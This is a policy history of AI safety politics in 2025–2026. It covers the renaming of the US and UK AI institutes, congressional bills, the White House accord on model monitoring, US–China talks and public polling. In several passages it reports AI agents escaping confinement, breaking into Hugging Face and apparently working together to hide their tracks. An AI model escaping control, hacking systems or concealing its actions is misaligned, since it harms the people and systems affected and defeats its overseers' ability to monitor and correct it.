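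The American explanation, on 3 June 2025, was much angrier in tone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", although the institute had no power to censor or regulate. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) keeps CAISI inside NIST and assigns it several familiar tasks, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Other tasks came from the new administration's agenda, such as comparing American systems with those of adversaries, looking for backdoors in the foreign ones, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

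| Work | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Moved to other programmes | Not among the listed tasks |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Kept | Kept |
| Tests under voluntary agreements | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of human control | Kept, in Kyle's letter | Not among the listed tasks |
| New or enlarged work | Crime, including AI-made images of child abuse | Foreign models, competition with China, resisting foreign rules |

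### Did research on loss of control survive?

In Britain, work on the original AI safety argument had explicit permission to continue. The AI Security Institute now says its mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" and to develop and test ways to reduce them. That wording is broad enough to cover nearly anything in the original argument. However, we can't tell from a mission statement and a minister's letter how many people work on the problem, and ministers talk far more about cyber-attacks. When Britain signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026, it highlighted research on how quickly AI systems were getting better at complex cyber-attacks in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

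In the United States the important word is "demonstrable". Nobody can demonstrate what future systems will do, so a centre that studies only demonstrable risks has to leave the central safety argument out until something goes wrong. Lutnick's list does include "covert, malicious behavior" by AI systems, but only by those of adversaries. In March 2026 NIST (2026) gave CAISI's five focus areas as:

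- helping AI spread through the American economy
- shaping the international environment in favour of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Loss of control might fit under secure deployment, but a reader couldn't tell from the list that it was once a main reason for having such an institute.

The staff changed less than the list did. As of July 2026 Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI, still had the title of head of AI safety at CAISI. Transformer's two sources said that the centre was continuing the testing and research it had done since Biden's time. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, said in January that the old institute and the new centre had "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently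 Establish CAISI*. CAISI therefore probably still had the people and methods to study loss of control, but without a mandate they could do so only if whoever was in charge allowed it.

### Britain's institute gets richer

The British institute got £240 million from the government in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million on 24 October 2026, after a run of security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

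The institute has also moved closer to the centre of government. In July 2026 the prime minister transferred the institute and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. A body with "security" in its name can make such connections more easily, and they give other parts of government a reason to want it to continue.

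Companies also use the British institute's work. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that the institute found, but none from CAISI.

The British institute tests models made in other countries, so political support in Britain cannot protect it from a decision by the American government. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The institute said that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said of how long that might last, "When you're reliant on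 someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

### America's centre gets sidelined

CAISI's budget has hardly changed. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year, the same as the initial budget in 2024 and about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. By that count, the British institute has almost six times as much money as CAISI. It also has more than three times as many staff.

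The centre was still active. In autumn 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Smith's *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that in March 2026 it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, work out how agencies should assess AI tools. In May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI had good access to models, since developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

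In the same months, the administration was undermining CAISI. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, apparently partly because of dislike for Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the new testing agreements, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

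CAISI was also marginal to the administration's biggest AI decisions of 2026. When the government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities involved, and his office seems to have run its own tests a few days before Anthropic's model went offline. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and his former AI adviser David Sacks, none of whom had to listen to CAISI. In June Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to the draft act's sponsors in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI will reportedly play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards the White House is now pursuing, but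 it is hard to see how it will do so without a director.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that findings will now be softened to suit the technology industry. Others think being close to Trump might bring the centre more attention and money.

By then it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The likely reason is a September directive telling the executive branch to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with the 2025 mission, with "SI" in place of "AI". Publishing has not stopped completely either.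 Under the new name, NIST has announced guidance on preparing for incidents while developers are training and evaluating AI systems, which is when some of the year's worst incidents happened. So at least one piece of work on AI systems getting out of hand has appeared since the change, even though the new name is the least safety-minded so far.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would give CAISI a basis in law. Obernolte had argued in January that it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to start a new agency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that Congress should make CAISI permanent but wanted it to focus on standards. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the CAISI provisions to an older bipartisan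 bill.

The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present allocation. It would also move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish assessments of their models' risks and hire independent auditors licensed by CAISI, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Companies would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations. The Cato Institute also notes that the provisions establishing CAISI would expire unless Congress renewed them.

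The same draft would block many state laws on AI development, and this clause nearly ended its chances. The trade union federation AFL-CIO and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation both objected, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, and most Democrats thought the clause too broad. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes how the advocacy group's advertisements attacked Trahan over state laws and left out what the draft would do for safety. Leicht liked the draft, but he concedes that the campaign had a rationale. Safety groups expect a better deal later, as more voters come to care about AI, and their allies in unions and child safety groups would never trade state laws for a stronger testing centre.

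A smaller bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would put CAISI into law without the rest. House spending rules limit it to $20 million. The bill would also order a study of whether CAISI belongs in NIST, since the Commerce Department's main job is to promote growth. According to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026), the Democrats take over the majority in January 2027, which makes a broad ban on state laws less likely. The CAISI provisions have support in both parties and could pass separately, though similar text has been before Congress for years.

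### Protection or surrender?

Two readings of the American renaming appeared within about a month. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, thought the government had abandoned long-term risk mitigation and public accountability for speed and competitiveness. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, made a similar complaint about the British change. He told UKAuthority (*AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*) that the government seemed to be turning from "safety" to "national security".

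Obernolte's proposal supports MacKenzie's reading. He is a Republican, and he wanted to multiply the centre's budget by ten, with encouragement from Trump's science adviser. It is hard to imagine either man doing that for a body called the AI Safety Institute after Ted Cruz and others had turned "safety" into a word for Democratic social policy. The new name probably helped the staff keep their jobs and continue testing models.

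It did not help them in the spring of 2026, when the trouble was Burns's former employer and what the reports might contain. CAISI had also given up its claim to AI safety in order to survive. By that summer, AI agents had broken out of tests at two leading companies, which demonstrated the risk of loss of control about as clearly as a risk can be demonstrated. An institute assigned to work on that risk would have had a strong case for leading the government's response. CAISI had Christiano and 40 evaluations, but its official priorities were adoption and China.

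Kyle conceded much less. He dropped bias, the topic most likely to attract the kind of attack seen in America, but kept the risks posed by the models themselves. Carvao's reading therefore fits the American case better than the British one.

Even in Britain, the change of name from "safety" to "security" may have done little to keep the institute's work going, since such work continued under either name where ministers wanted it. Canada and Australia still call their institutes AI safety institutes, and both countries signed agreements with the British one in 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* renews a 2024 partnership on the "Science of AI Safety" as one on AI security, but it commits both governments to sharing information on the risks of the most advanced models.

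## Warnings from inside the laboratories and the White House reply, 2026

By the spring of 2026 the Trump administration had spent more than a year arguing that AI needed fewer rules. Then Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, proved capable of carrying out cyberattacks. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, helped lead the government's response, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. He clashed at times with colleagues and technology companies over how to oversee the leading models without burdensome rules.

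The export controls on Mythos and Fable applied only to Anthropic, and one of its models went offline. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions a "temporary ban" on one of the company's more advanced models, presumably referring to this episode. The Pentagon had also tried to label Anthropic a security risk.

The other measure was the June order on voluntary 30-day reviews, which Trump signed more than 16 months after he revoked Biden's order. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, call it "full of loopholes" and point out that it excludes open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. The order reached much of the industry but, unlike the brief ban that affected one company, it was not binding.

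### From the Hugging Face attack to Amodei's essay

In July a large number of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their confines and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a large library of AI models and tools. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running code. Sanger and Volz report that the escaped agents appeared to work together to hide their tracks. After the break-in, Air Street Press's argument from the end of 2024 that agents were too unreliable for sophisticated crime was out of date.

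More than 1,300 computer scientists then called on the industry to slow down and the government to intervene, deliberately echoing Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. Many of them probably worked for AI companies, since *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that over 1,000 laboratory employees endorsed pacing AI development that month.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic, resigned in a series of public posts. He accused both companies of claiming to be deeply concerned while speeding towards "superhuman systems that can hack anything". The posts had 173 million views by late September. Around the same time Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10%.

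Four days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. He cited the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, the central step in I. J. Good's old argument about an intelligence explosion. Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Among other measures, he proposed outside evaluators and, eventually, international coordination that would include China.

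Elon Musk, who runs a rival company and remained close to Trump, replied "Dario is right." Sam Altman also agreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". At the Paris summit 19 months earlier, he had told Europeans that they didn't need to regulate more. Slowing down, unlike signing the extinction statement, would cost the companies money, and Altman acknowledged that there would be a cost.

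### The "hoax" posts

On 10 September, a reporter asked Trump whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, adding that his concern was losing to China. In a series of posts on 14 September, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He compared the warnings to the Russia investigation, his impeachments and climate change. The Los Angeles Times column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* quotes another post in which he blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" and recalled "their Global Warming Scam".

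Vance had complained in Paris that worrying about safety got in the way of winning. Trump was now claiming that there was nothing to worry about. Basu (2026) observes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put a long and complicated debate into terms his supporters have known for a decade. Someone who has never thought about AI already has an opinion on the Russia investigation, so the comparison is an efficient elite cue.

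Trump's allies questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings. Vance called the companies' pleas for regulation a "Trojan horse". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, spoke of an "orchestrated media campaign" to alarm the public, and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the outcry was a "psyop" tied to the election season. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for the new fear. On 14 September, Trump phoned Huang during an interview in front of thousands of technology executives and investors, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

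The president and vice-president disagreed about what regulation would do to AI companies. According to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026), Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Vance suspected that regulation would protect the companies. If Trump was right that it would ruin them, the obvious explanation for why their executives called for it is that they meant what they said.

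Many Republicans followed the president, including Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who did not want Congress to take up the issue. But Steve Bannon, one of Trump's best-known supporters, spoke at the same conference as the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and agreed with him that it was too dangerous to go ahead without a plan. Senators Josh Hawley and Ted Cruz wanted Congress to act. Cruz, who had linked AI safety standards to censorship in 2025, now told a hearing, "If you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't." At least in September, politicians did not split along party lines.

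### What came of the White House accord

On 29 September, 15 days after the "hoax" posts, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use and to set up internal teams to check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to hire outside auditors and to have independent board committees read the audits and make sure problems are fixed.

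The AI Responsibility Accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Vance praised the decision to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

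However, the accord includes a concession to the people Trump had attacked. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), explains that the internal controls must track the alignment of models and keep them from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. These controls address a modest, near-term version of the worry about losing control of AI. Trump could still consistently deny that AI will destroy humanity, but he could hardly call the whole subject a hoax after signing a document about preventing models from doing what OpenAI's agents did in July.

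Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. The force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. At its first meeting, it asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, one of the force's vice-chairs, heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, and was already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

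Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they agreed. The companies are to hire an auditor, form the internal team and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, when the board committees should also have met. Nine weeks after the ceremony, the accord had produced a timetable, but it was too early to know whether an auditor would find problems or how a company would respond.

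### What came of the talks with China

In his posts on 14 September, Trump claimed that Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but he did not say where. Eleven days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, prints the two governments' statements together. They are nearly identical, except that the American one has "SI" for super intelligence where the Chinese one has "AI".

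Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to a report in Chinese state media (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

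Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He said he still liked the name super intelligence, but "Problem is, it may be too super." WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump had called the technology "almost completely good" and rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before the meeting with Xi, his Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

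By December the two countries had a promised hotline and a spoken understanding about military AI, and Trump had changed his tone. The change is hard to explain because so much happened that month. Republicans had lost the midterm elections. Outages had grounded air travel and disrupted banks and government networks. Companies were patching software flaws that AI had found, and the Wall Street Journal attributes the outages to those patches. In The Straits Times' *Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism*, the top US intelligence official called the outages separate maintenance and technical problems and said no attack had caused them. According to the Journal's source, Cairncross lost his job days after the outages because he lacked the credentials for it, and Trump supported his removal. Huang, Trump's closest industry ally on AI, resigned from Nvidia after admitting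 to an affair with a woman whom American security services suspected of spying for China. Beijing calls the accusation groundless.

The United States and China had already agreed in September to hold talks, so these events cannot have prompted them. But the events may explain why Trump began to speak of guardrails soon after calling himself the only one needed.

Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement, but on 22 November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

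### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Some critics dismiss the warnings as advertising, because OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public and saying that a product could end civilisation implies that it is powerful. A more serious charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. The newsletter dossier.today, which supports Trump's policy, accuses Amodei of trying to create a cartel and Altman of helping to install a "duopoly".

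The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. Evaluations and audits cost roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one. If they cost $50 million a year, to use an invented figure, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it on them, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. A general slowdown also helps the companies in front, because competitors have less chance to catch up. Competition law exists partly to stop leading companies from agreeing to develop products more slowly. AI companies suggested that the government waive some antitrust rules to allow such an agreement, which Cruz opposed at the hearing.

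Another worry is the choice of outside evaluators, who the newsletter claims come from the same San Francisco circle as the companies. It also names Dustin Moskovitz as both a leading donor to groups that warn about AI and an early investor in Anthropic. Transformer's account of shared funders, offices and friendships in AI safety gives this complaint some support. The charge can hold even if everyone is sincere, because an executive who truly fears AI can still find it easy to believe in the kind of regulation that happens to protect the company.

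The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the corporate stories are plainly false. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) first cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get higher priority.

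Alexander also points to people who gave up money to speak. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, isn't worried about AI and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

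His other main argument is that Amodei can't have adopted these views to protect Anthropic, because he held them before founding it. In October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei did not work in technology, he debated how to deal with the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. The transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he talked on a podcast about getting AI organisations to cooperate on safety. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to the question "How do we win?"

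Researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to fill in the survey, and the percentages respondents gave are guesses. Alexander's expectation that the numbers would be higher now is also a guess. But the survey shows well enough that people with nothing to sell are afraid of AI too. Shares slipped on the first trading day after Amodei's essay, at the prospect of slower data centre construction, which is further evidence against the advertising theory.

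Alexander's evidence is much stronger against the charge of insincerity than against the charge of regulatory capture, because Amodei's fears in 2013 don't guarantee that the rules he wants in 2026 are fair to competitors. It makes sense to judge each rule separately. The draft Great American AI Act applies its auditing duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the start-up in the example above would pay nothing. The White House accord doesn't appear to apply to companies that did not sign it. Neither does much to keep small competitors out, though a company might sign a weak accord in the hope of avoiding a strict law. An antitrust waiver that let the leading companies set the industry's pace would deserve much more suspicion. Ferguson has made a similar distinction, warning against safety rules that give incumbents a "moat" while promising to enforce existing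 law against those companies.

The people offering reassurance also had commercial interests. Huang's company sold AI chips, and a slowdown would reduce its sales. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warning because he has money at stake has the same reason to dismiss Huang's optimism.

### Organised money on both sides

Johnston tried to find out who was behind the attacks on AI safety advocates that followed Coxon's resignation. Using keyword searches and AI tools, he collected over 10,000 tweets and identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine had been around for some time but became much more frequent immediately after the resignation.

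Many of the most active accounts were connected to the industry or the administration, including those of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Sacks's podcast, the White House and industry-backed political groups such as Leading the Future. Around the time of Trump's posts, the White House shared a message from a Pentagon account that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Johnston, who is on the side of AI safety, searched for accounts that were pushing the attacks, so he can show who the loudest were but not what share of all sceptics have industry ties. He also found heavy posting from people with no known connection to the industry, including a few on the left. He did not run the same search for accounts promoting AI safety, although he concedes that "a large number of well-funded groups" are trying to spread the message about AI risk. Coefficient Giving's grants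 give some idea of how much money such groups have.

Both campaigns therefore have rich backers, but that does not make either claim false. Money helps explain the speed of the reaction, because organisations with staff and talking points were ready when Coxon resigned. Opponents of the backlash could say the same about the groups that helped spread the alarm.

### Criticism from the left

Ryan Cooper, a writer at the left-wing magazine *The American Prospect*, shares the suspicion of a cartel but not Trump's enthusiasm for AI. In *AI Safety Needs More Evidence and Less Fruitcake Speculation*, Cooper (2026) complains that effective altruists have spent years building influence in Washington and have "effectively seized control" of the debate on AI regulation. He thinks that, as a result, people talk about imaginary future disasters when they should be discussing harms that are already happening.

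Cooper's main objection is that the arguments rest on vaguely defined hypothetical scenarios, to which nobody can attach a realistic probability. When AI does something impressive in mathematics, believers treat every other prediction as more likely too. Cooper has a good case on probabilities, because experts who were measuring something would not differ so much. Hinton has given a range of 10% to 50% for the destruction of humanity, Paul Christiano has spoken of even odds soon after AI reaches human level, and Kokotajlo says about 80%.

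Sanger and Volz suggest one reason to act without a reliable estimate of the risk. After the attacks of September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney held that the government must act on even a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon. That precedent should worry both sides, since similar reasoning helped lead the United States to invade Iraq over weapons that did not exist. The July attack, which Cooper himself mentions, is a better answer to him. It showed that a leading company could lose control of its own agents, which had been one of the hypothetical scenarios, though the steps from there to extinction remain speculative.

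### Was it a preference cascade?

Johnston calls the events after 8 September "a major preference cascade in support of AI safety", and the AI newsletter thezvi uses the same phrase. In Kuran's sense, this would mean that many people already held the view but hid it until others spoke. Alternatively, the Hugging Face attack and the publicity may have changed their minds. The evidence differs between groups.

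There is fairly good evidence that laboratory employees kept their worries about AI quiet. A nonprofit, Palisade Research, released interviews with laboratory staff about the risk of extinction, and the newsletter notes that people usually speak like this only after leaving, because of cultural pressure and sometimes a lack of permission. Companies that wanted to use the danger as advertising would have encouraged them to speak. Robert O'Callahan said he had enjoyed his job on a chip team at Google but resigned because AI was already progressing too fast. The timing also fits, since the greatest public reaction followed Coxon's posts, when nothing new had happened to the technology. But more than 1,000 employees had already signed their names in support of pacing in July, so by September their worry was not much of a secret inside the industry, even if most of the public had not heard of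 it.

The executives' concerns were already largely public. Amodei had been discussing the danger for 13 years, Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023, and Altman had signed the extinction statement. Returning to this old position was less risky for each of them once his rivals had agreed.

Members of Congress seem mostly to have been learning about the subject. Sanger and Volz report that until that week many lawmakers had thought about AI only in connection with local opposition to data centres. When Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, went to Washington to meet one representative, about six came in with questions such as "How much time do we have?" He thought it was the first time they had asked, and such basic questions suggest that they had not been secretly worried for years. A viewer of a later Senate hearing on rogue AI, quoted in the newsletter,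 was impressed that senators of both parties understood the idea of AI systems building their successors, and reported that one asked whether Congress should make this illegal. The viewer was delighted by the hearing and may have judged it generously.

Kuran's description best fits the administration's officials. Former officials told Sanger and Volz that some people in the White House and elsewhere in the government wanted to do more about AI safety but did not want to cross Trump. "There is a fear of getting ahead of the president," said Michael Garcia, who left the government's cybersecurity agency in June. He had seen technology executives phone the president to complain about a possible policy, which the administration then changed or dropped. These officials had not broken with Trump in public by September, so the clearest account of hidden worry concerns people who had not joined the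 supposed cascade.

The backlash may also have been a small cascade. Johnston found that its arguments had long been circulating quietly, so some sceptics may have held back while alarm was respectable and felt safer speaking after Trump's posts.

The investigations may produce better evidence. The FTC is expected to demand documents and testimony from the companies, and California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. Kuran's model will seem to fit the laboratories if messages from 2025 show that employees and managers expected a similar attack while their companies said little. If the messages show that hardly anyone had thought about it, the attack itself probably persuaded the staff. Anonymous surveys of the same staff before and after July would be even better evidence.

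Trump's talk of joint guardrails could be a similar test for officials. If it lasts, Republicans in government will have less reason to keep quiet, and some will probably say they were worried all along. Others may just be following the president's new cue. The two groups will sound the same in public, so only what they wrote or said in private before November could distinguish them.

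## American public opinion on AI and the 2026 midterm elections

Americans' concern about AI barely changed after their government turned against AI safety arguments in early 2025. In 2024, 51% of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share was 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026).

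In November 2021, Pew first asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence computer programs in daily life" made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that Pew opened the 2021 question with a short definition and now refers only to "artificial intelligence (AI)". The new wording may account for a little of the rise since 2021, though Pew treats the answers as one series.

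| Share more concerned than excited | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

The only big change in overall concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when it rose almost equally in both parties. ChatGPT was spreading in that period, and scientists and executives were signing warnings about AI, so we can't tell from the surveys which of the two alarmed people. Since 2023, concern has fallen by ten points among Republicans and risen by ten among Democrats, so the average hasn't changed.

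This is partisan sorting, and it happened mostly at the ends of the political spectrum. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but hardly changed among moderates in either party. Republicans' concern began to fall in 2024, when Biden was still president and their party was promising to repeal his AI order, so they could take their cue from the party. Democrats became more worried only after Trump returned to office. Their own leaders had given them little reason to, and many may have come to distrust AI because Trump was enthusiastic about it.

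Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University fits the picture of a steady public less well. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026. Some Americans may have relaxed about AI at about the same time as governments did. The 2026 survey is from early May, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### How many Americans fear extinction?

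The size of the majority against AI depends a good deal on the answers a pollster offers. Pew offers a middle option, which 37% of people chose in June, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 9–13 October, nearly everyone took a side, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 42% calling it good, according to *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an ABC News report in The Pulse of NH. Respondents were less negative about AI's effect on them personally, which 50% called good and 49% called bad.

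Roser compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers about AI in every one. He used only polls that recruit people at random and excluded the many opt-in online polls, which anyone can sign up for. To show how opt-in polls can mislead, he cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed.

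Questions about human extinction produce an even wider range of results. Quinnipiac University asked in September how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. Politico's poll, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), asked people to grade the risk. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of registered voters polled by the magazine The Argument thought extinction was likely. i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023.

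| Poll | Date | Answer counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | May 2023 | AI poses risks to humanity | 61% | i24NEWS |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | Jain |
| Politico | September 2026 | AI carries a "significant" risk of destroying humanity, or almost certainly will | 37% | The Blaze |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Roser |
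| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October 2026 | High risk of extinction | 33% | The Pulse of NH |

These answers are consistent, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well be concerned about it without calling it likely. About three in ten Americans consider extinction likely or a high risk, and a majority think it is possible enough to worry about. Advocates who quote the 73% figure as the share of Americans who expect AI to kill everyone misread it.

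The parties have also switched positions on whether AI endangers humanity. In 2023, 70% of Trump voters saw AI as a risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Biden voters. In the October 2026 poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

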